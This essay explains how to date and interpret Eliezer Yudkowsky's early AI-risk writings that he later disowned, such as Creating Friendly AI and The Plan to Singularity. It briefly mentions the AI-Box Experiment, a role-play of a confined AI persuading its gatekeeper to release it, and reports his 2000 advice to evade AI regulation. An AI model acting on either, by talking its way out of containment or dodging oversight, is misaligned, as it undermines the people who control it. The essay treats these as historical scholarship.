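# How to read early AI risk writings that their authors later declared obsolete

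## The early documents and why their author disowned them

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) is a nearly book-length document on how to design an AI that behaves benevolently towards people. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that Yudkowsky had co-founded a year earlier, published it on 15 June 2001. About ten years later, the institute's FAQ still linked to it. A reader who found the link noticed that the text looked old and had many dead links, and asked on the discussion site LessWrong whether it was worth reading.

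The replies, in a thread titled *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, differed. One person reported that Yudkowsky had said no. Another agreed with him that the text was obsolete, but knew a few people at the institute who thought it made important points that appear nowhere else. Someone else didn't know whether the institute would stand by the document or disavow it. A less charitable reading was that Yudkowsky condemned or deleted his old work as a matter of "brand control".

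Much of Yudkowsky's early writing is in the same position. He was one of the first people to write at length about the promise and danger of superhuman AI, and he later marked most of what he had published up to about 2002 as out of date. An obsolescence notice is a statement by an author or publisher, whether on the text itself or elsewhere, that the text no longer represents current thinking. A disavowal is a stronger statement that the author no longer holds, or no longer stands behind, what he wrote. Historians of AI safety want these texts because they show how the subject began, and critics want them for their forecasts, but both have to decide how to treat the notices.

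### From a mailing list to an institute

Yudkowsky, born in 1979 and mostly self-educated, was writing online from his early teens. Commenters on the LessWrong list *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* traced one of his pieces to 1993. In November 1996, when he was seventeen, he announced the essay *Staring into the Singularity* to the Extropians' mailing list.

The Extropians were a branch of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. In *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (1998), Max More, president of the Extropy Institute, defined extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity for improvement, and Extropians as those who seek to increase it. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) comes from a serious debate about the Singularity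 on the Extropians' mailing list. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who had popularised the term, took part, as did Yudkowsky.

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, predicted that technology would soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence. In Yudkowsky's texts "the Singularity" usually means just that event. The word also circulated in a second sense, which Gordon Worley described in the *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* as a time when technology progresses infinitely fast. In his account, an AI designs a processor twice as fast as its own, moves onto it, and so needs half as long for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes a time T, the later ones take T/2 + T/4 + T/8 and so on, which adds up to T, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2T. No physical process could keep this up forever, but the difference in meaning matters to anyone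 who collects old predictions, because a forecast of smarter-than-human AI by some date is a much weaker claim than a forecast of infinitely fast progress.

According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* entry, Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian" and Yudkowsky later gave it a more specific meaning. The older use covered anyone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, reserved the word for someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who works to that end. He traced the movement to transhumanism and Extropianism, with their individualism and dislike of authority, and, before them, to libertarian science fiction. His principle of "Nonsuppression" reflects that ancestry. He opposed banning or regulating nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular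 scale, even though he expected it to lead inevitably to a short planetwide war.

More was sure that human-level AI would come at some point, but he saw no reason why it should immediately become drastically superhuman, as the usual picture of the Singularity assumed. Yudkowsky began a reply that grew into *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which he announced in *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 1998) as about half finished at 210 kilobytes. The document's subject was the seed AI, a program that starts below human level, redesigns itself to become more intelligent, and then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again.

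*Singularity Analysis* (1998), Yudkowsky's shorter reply to More, contains the clearest account of how he thought this would go. It uses three quantities: power, the computing hardware the AI can use; efficiency, how much intelligence the program gets out of a given amount of power; and intelligence, the result of the two together. A more intelligent AI can optimise its own code better, which raises its efficiency and so raises its intelligence again. Whether this loop runs away depends on the slope of efficiency against intelligence, which he wrote as de/di. Where the slope is close to zero, a gain in intelligence adds almost no efficiency, and the AI stalls at what he called a bottleneck. Past what he called the Transcend Point, each gain in intelligence produces another that is at least as large, or large enough to keep the process going.

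He guessed that the AI would stall somewhere short of human ability, while it still could not understand its own architecture, and that once it broke through it would pass the human level quickly. He repeated several times that More could be right, and he allowed that with an unlucky combination of hardware and efficiency an AI might stay at the human level for years, though ten at most. Readers who know Yudkowsky's later confidence about rapid self-improvement may be surprised by this hedging, and a notice that the document is obsolete would not lead them to look for it.

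Building an AI was already Yudkowsky's life goal by June 1999, as he told a member of the mailing list who asked whether he had started (*Re*, 1999). *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), which he revised into 2001, set out how to reach that goal. Volunteers would develop an AI architecture in the open, as programmers had developed the operating system Linux. A commercial industry would then grow up around the architecture, and finally a seed AI would run on rented supercomputers. His target was 2010, and preferably 2005. He chose those years as a deadline rather than as the most likely date, because he thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race and superintelligence the best chance of surviving it.

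The Plan also proposed a non-profit organisation, the Singularity Institute, which would start with one or two full-time developers. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded it in July 2000, on the 27th according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The plan soon changed so that a private research team, rather than the open-source industry, would design the seed AI. In an early notice to supporters, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky wrote that the institute was currently analysing seed AI, Friendly AI and the Singularity, and that its long-term purpose was to implement the Singularity directly.

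This may surprise readers who associate the organisation with warnings about AI and know it as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the name it took in 2013 according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry. According to Wikipedia's article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the founders set out to accelerate AI and turned to its risks from 2005. That date may be about right for the institute's main effort, but *Creating Friendly AI*, which came out within a year of the founding, already addressed concerns about how a superhuman AI would behave.

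Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" in that document to mean AI systems whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. He applied the term to any system advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, with no upper limit. He therefore ruled out any method that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because self-improvement would eventually defeat it. The capital F marks a technical term for behaviour that a human would roughly call friendly. The term implies nothing about what goes on inside the system, so a Friendly AI need not have anything like human affection.

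### The documents in order

These are the texts that a reader is most likely to meet, with the thesis of each:

- November 1996, *Staring into the Singularity*. Humans cannot comprehend minds smarter than their own, so it is futile to discuss life after the Singularity, and the thing to do meanwhile is to get there as fast as possible. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, summed it up in nearly these words when he announced it.
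- September 1998, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. Programmers can design an AI that understands and improves itself, and they should do so without fixed rules of the kind Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. Version 2.0a followed on 18 May 2000, when Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE*, told the list that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived".
- 1998, *Singularity Analysis*. An AI that reaches human ability will probably not stop there, because it will combine human-like thought with the speed of a computer and with direct access to its own code.
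- 1999 to 2000, *The Plan to Singularity*. A deliberate effort could produce a seed AI by 2010, and has to, if superintelligence is to arrive before nanotechnological war.
- 1 January 2000, *The Singularitarian Principles*. The Singularity is desirable for humanity as a whole, and whoever thinks so should pursue it as a personal goal without waiting for leaders or permission.
- 15 June 2001, *Creating Friendly AI*. Designers can build benevolence into the goal system of an AI, provided they stop expecting it to share the selfishness and resentment that evolution gave to humans.
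- 2002, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, attributed general intelligence to many specialised processes that depend on each other, and described them at five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.
- May 2004, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. An AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought better, which may differ from what they literally ask for.

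The last of these, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), is the paper that people in the LessWrong thread named as the main replacement for *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky presented it as an update to the part of the theory about what a Friendly AI is supposed to be trying to do. This time he put the notice of obsolescence in the document itself, joking in the opening lines that the text should not become "dreadfully obsolete" until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and then adding that it had taken two days.

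The dates in the list are dates of first publication, which can mislead because Yudkowsky revised his web pages in place. The *Principles* carry the date 1 January 2000, but the widely copied version 1.0.2 includes changes up to 19 April 2001, and in it he discusses Friendly AI as a recent invention. The 1996 essay presents the same problem. A commenter on the LessWrong *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* wondered how the essay could mention the Singularity Institute four years before the institute existed. Another replied that the earliest copy they could find dated from 2000 and that Yudkowsky had added links to the new organisation. A sentence from such a copy is good evidence of what he was willing to publish in 2000. For 1996, the mailing list announcement is safer because it is a short, dated message.

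### The change of mind behind the notices

Most of the notices stem from a single reversal in Yudkowsky's thinking. In 1996 he wanted superintelligence as fast as possible, and as late as the *Plan* he still saw it as the way to escape other dangers. He later came to think that a superintelligence with a badly designed goal system would itself be the catastrophe, and that haste made this more likely. He described the change in a series of posts that includes *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008).

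The documents show that Yudkowsky changed his mind more slowly than the word "reversal" suggests. In the *Principles*, as revised in April 2001, he recalled once being sure that a superintelligent being would also be "super-ethical". He still thought this was probably true, but he no longer assumed that such ethics would look like kindness or love to a human. In the same text he held that creating the Singularity as fast as possible was humanity's best chance of survival. He was also prepared to argue that a superintelligence certain to exterminate everyone might still be a goal worth sharing, because dying in the creation of something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age.

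Two months later he published *Creating Friendly AI*, where he wrote that the future of humanity was at stake and that failure could do as much harm as success could do good. Yet he still did not oppose rapid development. In the table of contents, he put minus signs beside regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology altogether) and a plus sign beside selective support. Worley took a similar position in his FAQ. He considered the chances of disaster high at the time and proposed research on Friendly AI as the remedy, but he did not think the danger justified delay. A reader who assumes that Yudkowsky was either a reckless enthusiast or a prophet of doom in 2001 will misread much of what he wrote that year.

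Anyone using these texts as evidence therefore has to work out what Yudkowsky believed when he wrote a given passage, and what his later notice adds. The passage itself answers much of the first question, once the reader has the right version and date. The second is harder because a notice written years later is direct evidence of what he thought at that later time. It is evidence about 2001 only to the extent that he remembered 2001 correctly and made clear which claims he was retracting.

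## Finding and dating the notice

A notice of obsolescence is useful as evidence only if the reader knows which text it applies to, when the author wrote it and how much it covers. With Yudkowsky's early writing this takes some work. The same essay may survive in several copies, and his two broadest notices stand on pages that a reader of the essays has no particular reason to open. It helps to go in this order:

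1. Collect every surviving copy of the text, under every title and at every address it has had. Write down the version number and the date of last revision for each.
2. Look for notices at the top and bottom of each copy, and then on the other pages that the author or publisher controlled, such as the author's homepage, his list of essays and the institute's FAQ.
3. Date each notice separately from the text. If it has no date of its own, find the last copy of the page without it and the first copy with it. The author added it some time between the two.
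4. Copy the notice out word for word, including the boundary year and any exceptions, because a paraphrase can easily shift the boundary.

The main tool for dating a notice is the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of dated copies of web pages. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the Wayback Machine's first copy of the institute's website to 14 September 2000 and lists moves to new domains in June 2012 and February 2013. A search under the present address alone will miss the institute's pages from its first twelve years.

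### Two blanket notices with different boundaries

A blanket notice covers everything an author wrote before a certain date. Yudkowsky put two on his personal website, with different cutoff dates.

Yudkowsky posted one such notice on his homepage. Its older wording survives because a reader quoted it in a LessWrong comment and asked what had replaced the old ideas. He called most of his old writing "horrifically obsolete". He told readers to assume that anything from 2001 or earlier came from "a different person" who happened to share his name, and added that "2002-2003 is an iffy call".

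The comment helps date the notice to roughly between 2003 and 2008. Yudkowsky can hardly have called his writing of 2003 an iffy call before that year had begun, and the phrase sounds as if he was looking back from some distance. Someone who answered the question joked about having information from the future and pointed to *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, an essay from 2008. The joke makes most sense if the question was older than the essay.

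The page about the Singularity on the same website has a stricter rule. There Yudkowsky wrote that he now considers everything "dated 2002 or earlier" to be "completely obsolete". The page has no date, and its text comes from different periods. One line mentions a book that is "now supposed to come out in late 2006", so he must have written it in 2006 or not long before. Another uses the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the institute adopted on 30 January 2013. The notice could come from either period or the years between. It introduces the list of essays that contains the 2006 line, so about 2006 is a reasonable guess, but confirming it would require an archived copy of the page.

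The two ranges overlap, so this evidence doesn't show which notice came first. It would be a mistake to write that Yudkowsky first disowned his work up to 2001 and later extended the cutoff by a year. Recent versions of both pages use the name MIRI, so the two cutoffs have apparently appeared on one website at the same time.

The homepage notice has also changed. In July 2026, Yudkowsky still attributed anything from 2001 or earlier to a different person of the same name, but he had added "I do not share his opinions," which makes the notice a disavowal. He had also removed the remarks about horrific obsolescence and about 2002 and 2003, so the homepage no longer commented on his writing from those two years. The page has no record of the earlier wording, so a citation of "the notice on Yudkowsky's homepage" needs the exact words and the date of the copy.

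At least one reader took the phrase about a different person literally. In the comments on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications*, one commenter asked for a story Yudkowsky wrote at about fourteen, and another replied that its author was a different person with the same name. The first pointed out that the date and the unusual middle name matched, and the second admitted misreading Yudkowsky's attempt to distance himself from his youth.

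### Which documents change status

*Creating Friendly AI* and everything before it are obsolete by either notice's cutoff date. Whether Yudkowsky's writings from 2002 and 2003 count as obsolete depends on which notice is used.

The most important case is *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which Yudkowsky announced in draft on 7 April 2002. The paper was an iffy call under the old homepage wording, and the present homepage wording does not cover it. The blanket rule on the Singularity page makes it completely obsolete, but Yudkowsky gave the paper its own, milder notice further down that page, which a reader who stops at the blanket rule will miss.

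The paper also shows that "dated" can refer to either the year of writing or the year of publication. Yudkowsky called it a chapter he wrote in 2002, but the edited volume it was written for had still not appeared when he described it on the website. A bibliography that lists the chapter under the book's year would place it several years outside the boundary. The year of writing is the sensible one to use when deciding whether the notice applies.

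It is less clear whether the rule covers the AI-Box Experiment, a role-play in which one person plays an AI confined to a computer and tries to persuade another, the gatekeeper, to let it out. The first two rounds took place in March and July 2002, so a strict reader might count the experiment as obsolete. Yet Yudkowsky lists his page about it among the current essays, above the heading "Older Essays". He may have written or revised the page after 2002, or he may not have meant the rule to be applied so strictly.

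The old homepage wording put *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayesian Reasoning*, from 2003, in the doubtful period. The rule on the Singularity page does not cover it, and on the homepage of July 2026 Yudkowsky recommends it as one of his popular essays. It introduces a piece of probability theory, and there is no sign that he ever doubted it. A boundary year is a quick way to sort hundreds of pages and messages, but it will include some texts that the author had no objection to.

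Other people's summaries tend to drop these differences. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) discussed Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster and referred to a blanket statement "disavowing his pre-2003 work". That matches the Singularity page, which says "2002 or earlier". The homepage's cutoff is a year earlier, so it does not cover *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a 2002 work that Garfinkel discusses.

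The person who compiled *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* set a later cutoff than either of Yudkowsky's, writing that, as far as they knew, everything on AI before 2006 was now obsolete. That would include *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the usual replacement for *Creating Friendly AI*, which neither of Yudkowsky's cutoffs covers. The compiler's remark may be a fair opinion about a fast-moving field, but it is not a notice from the author or his publisher, and readers should not cite it as Yudkowsky's view.

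### The versions of *Creating Friendly AI*

*Creating Friendly AI* started as a chapter of *Coding a Transhuman AI*. In September 2000 Yudkowsky said he was taking a break from that document to write a small subpaper called "Friendly AI". He released it for comment on 18 April 2001. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) told the Extropians' list that it was about 740 kilobytes long, compared with 360 for the rest of the parent document, and that this was an "open commentary" version and not the official launch.

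Yudkowsky's version history, at the end of the finished document, lists eleven versions between 16 January and 15 June 2001. He put the first four online without linking them to the institute's main website. The April release was version 0.9. On 18 May he split the parent document into *General Intelligence and Seed AI* and *Creating Friendly AI*. Two versions from early June never went online, and version 1.0 followed on 15 June.

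The text grew by about a fifth between the April release and version 1.0, from 748 to 909 kilobytes. Some of the changes affect the theory. On 10 June he added a section on "cleanly causal" goal systems, in which every subgoal is just a belief about what leads to the AI's main goal, and moved material into it from elsewhere. April's "causal rewrite semantics" became "causal validity semantics", his term for a design that would let an AI notice errors in the basic ideas behind its own goal system. The June text is therefore an uncertain guide to what he thought in April.

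When a quotation has no version number, its section number may help to identify the version. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who thought that the institute neglected politics, quoted a passage in which Yudkowsky expected any regulations passed by Congress to be unworkable. Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) cites it as section 4.2.1. In the April contents list, the section on regulation is 4.4.2.1, because all of "Friendly AI" was then chapter 4 of the larger work. Removing the first 4 gives Hibbard's number, so he was probably using a web version made after the split. In the PDF now in circulation, the section on regulation is 6.2.1, and section 4.2.1 discusses pain and pleasure.

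That PDF is the copy most likely to mislead. Its title page has the institute's later name, MIRI, but its suggested citation gives the date 15 June 2001. The reference list includes a web page accessed on 24 November 2012, and the preface gives contact addresses at the domain the institute began to use in February 2013. Someone was evidently typesetting the document in late 2012 and finished this version in 2013 or later.

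The main text is labeled version 1.0, but its editors changed the typeface and updated the contact details. The reference list also includes a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom dated 2002. Yudkowsky may have cited an early draft in 2001, with the editors adding the publication details later, or the editors may have added the reference themselves. The version history ends on 15 June 2001, so it doesn't show which happened. A web copy from 2001 is better evidence of what Yudkowsky had read by then than the PDF is.

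The PDF has no obsolescence notice on the title page, in the preface or in the version history, where a reader would look for one. The preface still calls version 1.0 the current version and invites comments. The editors were reissuing an old document and left most of its wording alone, including sentences that were no longer true, so none of this shows that the institute still endorsed the theory in 2013.

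The older web copy apparently gave no clear warning either, since the reader who asked about it in *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ* had to learn of its status from other people. The Alignment Forum's wiki page *Creating Friendly AI*, which summarises the theory at length and largely in the present tense, also has no notice. The only notices that cover the original document are the two blanket ones, both on Yudkowsky's personal website.

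### Mirrors, stamps and silent changes

A mirror is a copy of a page that someone else keeps on another site. It shows the page as it was on the day it was copied, so it can mislead a reader whether or not it includes a notice.

The widely available mirror of *The Plan to Singularity* includes, in three places, a notice that much of the document has become obsolete since the institute was founded in July 2000. Yudkowsky made the plan public on 1 January 2000 without any such qualification, and *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the notice to 1 September, eight months later. A reader who sees only the mirror could easily assume that the plan was published with the notice. The mirrored copy was last modified on 25 April 2001, which is the date of neither the plan nor the notice.

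The mirror of version 1.0.2 of Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* opens with no notice. About ten years later, a participant in the LessWrong thread on *Creating Friendly AI* mentioned a big "obsolete" warning at the top of the *Principles*. Yudkowsky may have added the warning after someone made the copy, so a mirror without a notice isn't evidence that the author still stands by the text.

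The owner of a mirror may also have added a notice. Yudkowsky let anyone copy *Singularity Analysis* (1998) if they left nothing out, linked to the original, and clearly marked and attributed any changes. If the mirror's owner followed these terms, an unsigned notice comes from Yudkowsky. But a reader can't check this from the mirror alone, and should look for the same words on a copy from his own site.

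Dates on a page cause similar trouble. Two archived copies of Yudkowsky's April 2001 announcement have the same text, with the same date and time at the top, and differ only in layout and in the automatic stamp at the foot. One stamp is from May 2001 and the other from November 2002, because the stamps record when software built the archive page. A copyright line can also be wrong by a year. Until 18 April 2001, the online drafts of *Creating Friendly AI* had a copyright line with the year 2000, left over from the parent document, above text that Yudkowsky was still writing in 2001.

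Hibbard also revised his work silently. His critique is dated 9 May 2003, but it opens with a note pointing to his critique of the institute's "more recent" theory of Collective Volition. That was the original name of *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2004, so Hibbard must have added the note at least a year after that date. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is easier to date because Yudkowsky labelled his afterthought as an update. In it, he said the text was still close to correct.

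The table lists the main cases. "Singularity page" means the page of that name on Yudkowsky's personal website, and the two blanket notices have their own rows.

| Document | Date of text | Notice | Date of notice | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Plan to Singularity* | 1 January 2000 | On the document | 1 September 2000 | Much of the document, chiefly its strategy and the sections on founding an institute |
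| *The Singularitarian Principles* | 1 January 2000, revised 19 April 2001 | At the top of a later copy, according to a LessWrong commenter; absent from the mirror | After April 2001 and by about 2011 | Uncertain; the commenter thought that only a few sentences had prompted it |
| *Creating Friendly AI* 1.0 | 15 June 2001 | None at the front or back of the PDF; both blanket notices apply | As for the blanket notices | The whole document |
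| *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* | Draft of April 2002 | Its own entry on the Singularity page, besides the blanket notice there | Entry written in 2006 or shortly before | The entry withdraws it as a basis for building AI and keeps it as a hypothesis about human intelligence |
| *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayesian Reasoning* | 2003 | Old homepage wording only | Probably 2003 to 2008 | Doubtful period; no comment in the later wording |
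| *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* | May 2004 | In the opening lines | Two days later, by the author's account | A new insight, with the text still roughly right |
| All writing from 2001 or earlier | Up to 2001 | Homepage | Old wording probably 2003 to 2008; new wording in place by July 2026 | Treat as the work of a different person; the new wording also rejects that person's opinions |
| All writing from 2002 or earlier | Up to 2002 | Singularity page | Perhaps about 2006 | Completely obsolete |

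## Working out what a notice takes back

A reader who has found a notice, dated it and copied it out still has to decide what the author meant by "obsolete". In Yudkowsky's notices, and in his other remarks about his early writing, the word can stand for at least five kinds of change:

- Events overtook a plan. The author found another way to the same goal, or finished part of the work. He may still hold the goal and the beliefs behind it.
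- The author abandoned a design. He no longer expects the method to do the job he meant it for, though the ideas in it may be good for something else.
- A better text replaced the old one. He wants people to read the new version, which tells them little about whether the old one was wrong.
- The author now thinks a claim is false. That claim falls, together with whatever he derived from it, but the rest of the text may survive.
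- The author regrets a moral stance. He would no longer defend what he urged or was willing to accept, whatever he thinks of the factual claims around it.

You can usually tell these notices apart by asking what reason the author gave and what he did not withdraw. It helps to write the answer as a full sentence that includes what was withdrawn, the reason and the date. "Yudkowsky declared the plan obsolete", for example, omits the reason and the date and doesn't specify which plan.

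### The notice on *The Plan to Singularity*

When Yudkowsky published the plan in January 2000, he argued that no single team with realistic funding could build a seed AI, because a mind was too complex. He thought a team working alone would spend all its resources on a few simple algorithms and rudimentary tools. He therefore wanted to spread the work among volunteers and companies. He expected companies to adopt the open-source architecture because it made software cheaper to write, first as an intelligent debugger and later as part of the programming language itself. Their profits would bring in more programmers and computing power, and the project would get the improvements back.

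He withdrew this argument about resources in a notice he added in September 2000. He wrote that a better understanding of seed AI, set out in the second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, might make it possible to build one with fewer resources than he had thought. The AI industry might then be unnecessary, and the institute did not currently plan to work in the open. Three stages of a seed AI designed by a private team had replaced a long series of technologies. The sections on how to set up an institute were obsolete because the institute now existed.

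So Yudkowsky had become more optimistic, and in September 2000 he thought building superintelligence would be easier than he had previously believed. A reader who knows him for his later warnings and sees "obsolete" at the top of a plan to do so by 2010 will probably guess that he had begun to doubt whether the project was feasible or wise. A historian would be wrong to cite this notice as an early sign of caution.

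He also wrote that the strategies in the document would still be "a valid fallback plan" if seed AI turned out to be harder than he expected. An author who thinks a strategy is mistaken doesn't usually keep it as a fallback. He had set the old plan aside because he had found what looked like an easier route.

The notice affects the parts of the document very differently:

| Part of the plan | Status after the notice of September 2000 |
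|---|---|
| Open-source development of the core architecture | Dropped for the time being, kept as a fallback |
| An AI industry built around that architecture | Perhaps unnecessary, kept as a fallback |
| The sequence of technologies leading to a seed AI | Compressed into three stages |
| How to found a Singularity Institute | Mostly obsolete, because the institute existed |
| Seed AI as the way to outrun nanotechnological war | Not mentioned |
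| Target date of 2010, preferably 2005 | Not mentioned |
| Winning support and avoiding public opposition | Not mentioned |
| Resisting or evading regulation of AI | Not mentioned |

Yudkowsky revised the page as late as April 2001 and left the parts in the rows marked "not mentioned" as they were, so he probably still accepted them, at least in outline. But his list of obsolete parts may be incomplete, since he wrote that "much of" the document had become obsolete and introduced his examples with "in particular".

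Readers are most likely to get the last row wrong. In the plan, Yudkowsky told supporters to be ready to act against attempts to regulate AI, and to evade the regulations if those attempts succeeded. He thought some laws might force the open-source project to move to Australia or even China. There was no longer an open-source project to move, so the relocation plans were obsolete, but he did not take back his attitude to regulation in the notice. A modern reader may find this the most objectionable passage in the document and assume that he retracted all of it, but would need a later source to show that he did.

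An author can also give up a plan without giving up the forecasts in it. Yudkowsky dropped the AI industry from his plan because he thought he could do without it, but he did not claim that such an industry would never appear. Companies now sell AI programming assistants on a large scale, though the technology is very different from the architecture he had in mind. A reader who skipped the "obsolete" part of the plan would miss one of the later developments he anticipated.

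### When a later notice covers an earlier one

The notice of 2000 depended on a theory, and Yudkowsky later disowned the theory as well. His blanket notice on the Singularity page covers the plan, the notice on the plan and the second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*. The layers are easier to follow in order of date:

1. In January 2000 he thought that a seed AI needed an open-source movement and an industry.
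2. In September 2000 he thought that his new theory might make them unnecessary, and he kept them as a fallback.
3. Some years later, perhaps about 2006, he called all of this material completely obsolete.

The plan does not come back into force just because the theory that made it obsolete turned out not to be good. The notice of 2000 seems to suggest otherwise, since it describes the plan as a fallback in case seed AI proved less tractable, but the blanket notice also covers that remark. By the time Yudkowsky wrote the blanket notice, he feared a badly designed goal system, and that objection applied to both routes.

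The blanket notice does not contain that objection or any other reason. Yudkowsky wrote on the page that he considered the material obsolete, then went on to a list of essays. Readers can't tell from this whether a given document was a superseded plan, a failed design or a moral embarrassment. The reasons must come from elsewhere, such as his 2008 essays. A careful writer will cite those essays for the reasons and the notice only to show that he had stopped vouching for the text.

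The earlier notice remains useful even though a later one covers it. Dated 2000, it gives Yudkowsky's view at the time of a document from eight months before, so it is contemporaneous evidence of his optimism that year, despite his later disavowal. Removing it from the record because it is "obsolete" would discard the best evidence of how his strategy changed between January and September.

### Notices that keep part of the text

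In his entry for *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky retracts one use of the paper's theory and keeps another. He no longer considered it useful for building an AI from scratch, but thought it "still stands as a decent hypothesis" about how human general intelligence evolved.

The distinction makes sense if human intelligence is one kind among many, because a description of the human mind could then be roughly right and still be of little help to an engineer. Yudkowsky made a similar point years later in an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He said he did not expect the first strong AIs to come out of neuroscience, just as the first airplanes did not look like birds. He did not give this as his reason for demoting the paper, so it is only a plausible explanation.

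A critic can fairly cite the paper to show that Yudkowsky once had an unworkable approach to building AI, since he has conceded this. But a critic who writes that he rejected the paper's account of human thought is contradicting the entry. The blanket notice on the same page would support that second claim, but an author's comment on a specific text is a better guide to his view of it than a general notice.

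*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* shows how little a notice can reveal, even when it is dated and in the right place. Yudkowsky reported in the notice that the insight he had joked about had come after two days, but he did not describe it. Readers know that something in the document was out of date almost at once, and that he thought the error was modest, but they can't tell from the notice where the error is.

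Later readers filled the gap with their own wording. In the LessWrong discussion *what i think if not why*, a commenter recalled that Yudkowsky had marked the document "slightly obsolete" in 2004 and complained that there had been no word of progress since. The word "slightly" is the commenter's, though it summarizes the update fairly.

A more useful warning comes later in the document. Yudkowsky introduced three quantities called spread, muddle and distance, which describe how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, how much they contradict each other, and how hard they would be to explain to the person now. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more elegant once he had worked out more of the theory. Relying on the exact definition of muddle is therefore riskier than citing the general proposal.

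### A text replaced by a better one

*Singularity Fun Theory* is a short essay about whether people who live for millions of years would get bored. It opens with a one-line notice that the Fun Theory Sequence on LessWrong has made the page obsolete. The essay is dated 25 January 2002. LessWrong opened in 2009, so Yudkowsky must have added the notice at least seven years later.

In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky (2002) started from the observation that solving a new, complex problem is fun. Smarter minds generalise better, so they run out of any particular kind of problem sooner. Someone who has solved an ordinary Rubik's Cube may still find a four-dimensional version new, while a more intelligent being would regard it as the same puzzle. But such a being can also understand problems that were out of reach before, and he thought there were more of these than of the problems it had exhausted.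 If its emotions were attached to the subproblems as well as to the final goal, it could go on enjoying itself indefinitely.

Yudkowsky gave no reason for the notice beyond the existence of the newer essays, so a reader can't conclude from it that any of this is wrong. He also left the old essay online in full. To find out whether he had changed his mind about a particular step, the reader has to look for that step in the replacement.

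Several passages in the essay suggest which steps to check first. Yudkowsky admitted that he lacked the mathematics to show that the amount of fun grows exponentially with intelligence. He called his definition of fun sufficient but not necessary, then some pages later proposed a condition that was both. He referred readers to *Creating Friendly AI* for the background on human emotions, so the essay relies on a document he has disowned. He also allowed that if an objective morality existed, the idea of fun might have nothing to do with the real problem, in which case the paper would be "totally irrelevant".

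His own website treats the essay inconsistently. The Singularity page lists "A Theory of Fun" among its current essays, with a description that closely follows the opening questions of *Singularity Fun Theory*. If the link leads to that essay, as it very probably does, the page presents a text from January 2002 as current a few lines below the blanket notice that covers it. The essay's own notice gives a third status, replaced by something better, and is the most informative of the three because it names the replacement.

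### False claims and regretted stances

No notice on a single document retracts a major factual claim as plainly false. Yudkowsky did change his mind about such claims, but the evidence is scattered through the texts. The clearest example is his earlier belief that a superintelligence would be good to people because it was so intelligent.

Yudkowsky had already begun to retreat from it in the April 2001 version of *The Singularitarian Principles*, where he marked as "unknown" the idea that such ethics would mean kindness and love. In the later interview with Horgan, he said that a world where all sufficiently advanced AIs are inevitably nice is conceivable, and that his institute's work would have been unnecessary in such a world. He also said that outcomes are not good by default. He had first treated the claim as certain, then as partly doubtful, and finally as a possibility he evidently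 did not expect to be true.

Labeling the *Principles* just "obsolete" would hide the middle stage of his change of mind. In the 2001 passage, he partly retracts an earlier belief, within a document he later disowned. A reader who quotes the phrase about superintelligence being ethical without the "unknown" that follows will attribute to him a view he had already started to give up.

The *Principles* may also be an example of a regretted moral stance. The reader in *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ* who reported the "obsolete" warning on the *Principles* attributed it to a few sentences that supported "the Singularity" when they should have supported a friendly one. Archived copies of Yudkowsky's site from after April 2001 may show whether he gave a reason.

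The *Principles* gives some reason to doubt that only a few sentences were at fault. Yudkowsky let Singularitarians limit their support to a particular kind of Singularity, but did not require them to. Under the principle he called Globalism, someone could believe that the Singularity would exterminate humanity and go on to better things, and still count as a Singularitarian, provided they expected to be exterminated too. He also considered that superintelligences might break humans up for spare atoms, and wrote that perhaps they would be right to do so. Adding the word "friendly" in a few places would not have fixed this. If the warning did give the narrow reason that the reader described, Yudkowsky withdrew less than a modern reader would expect.

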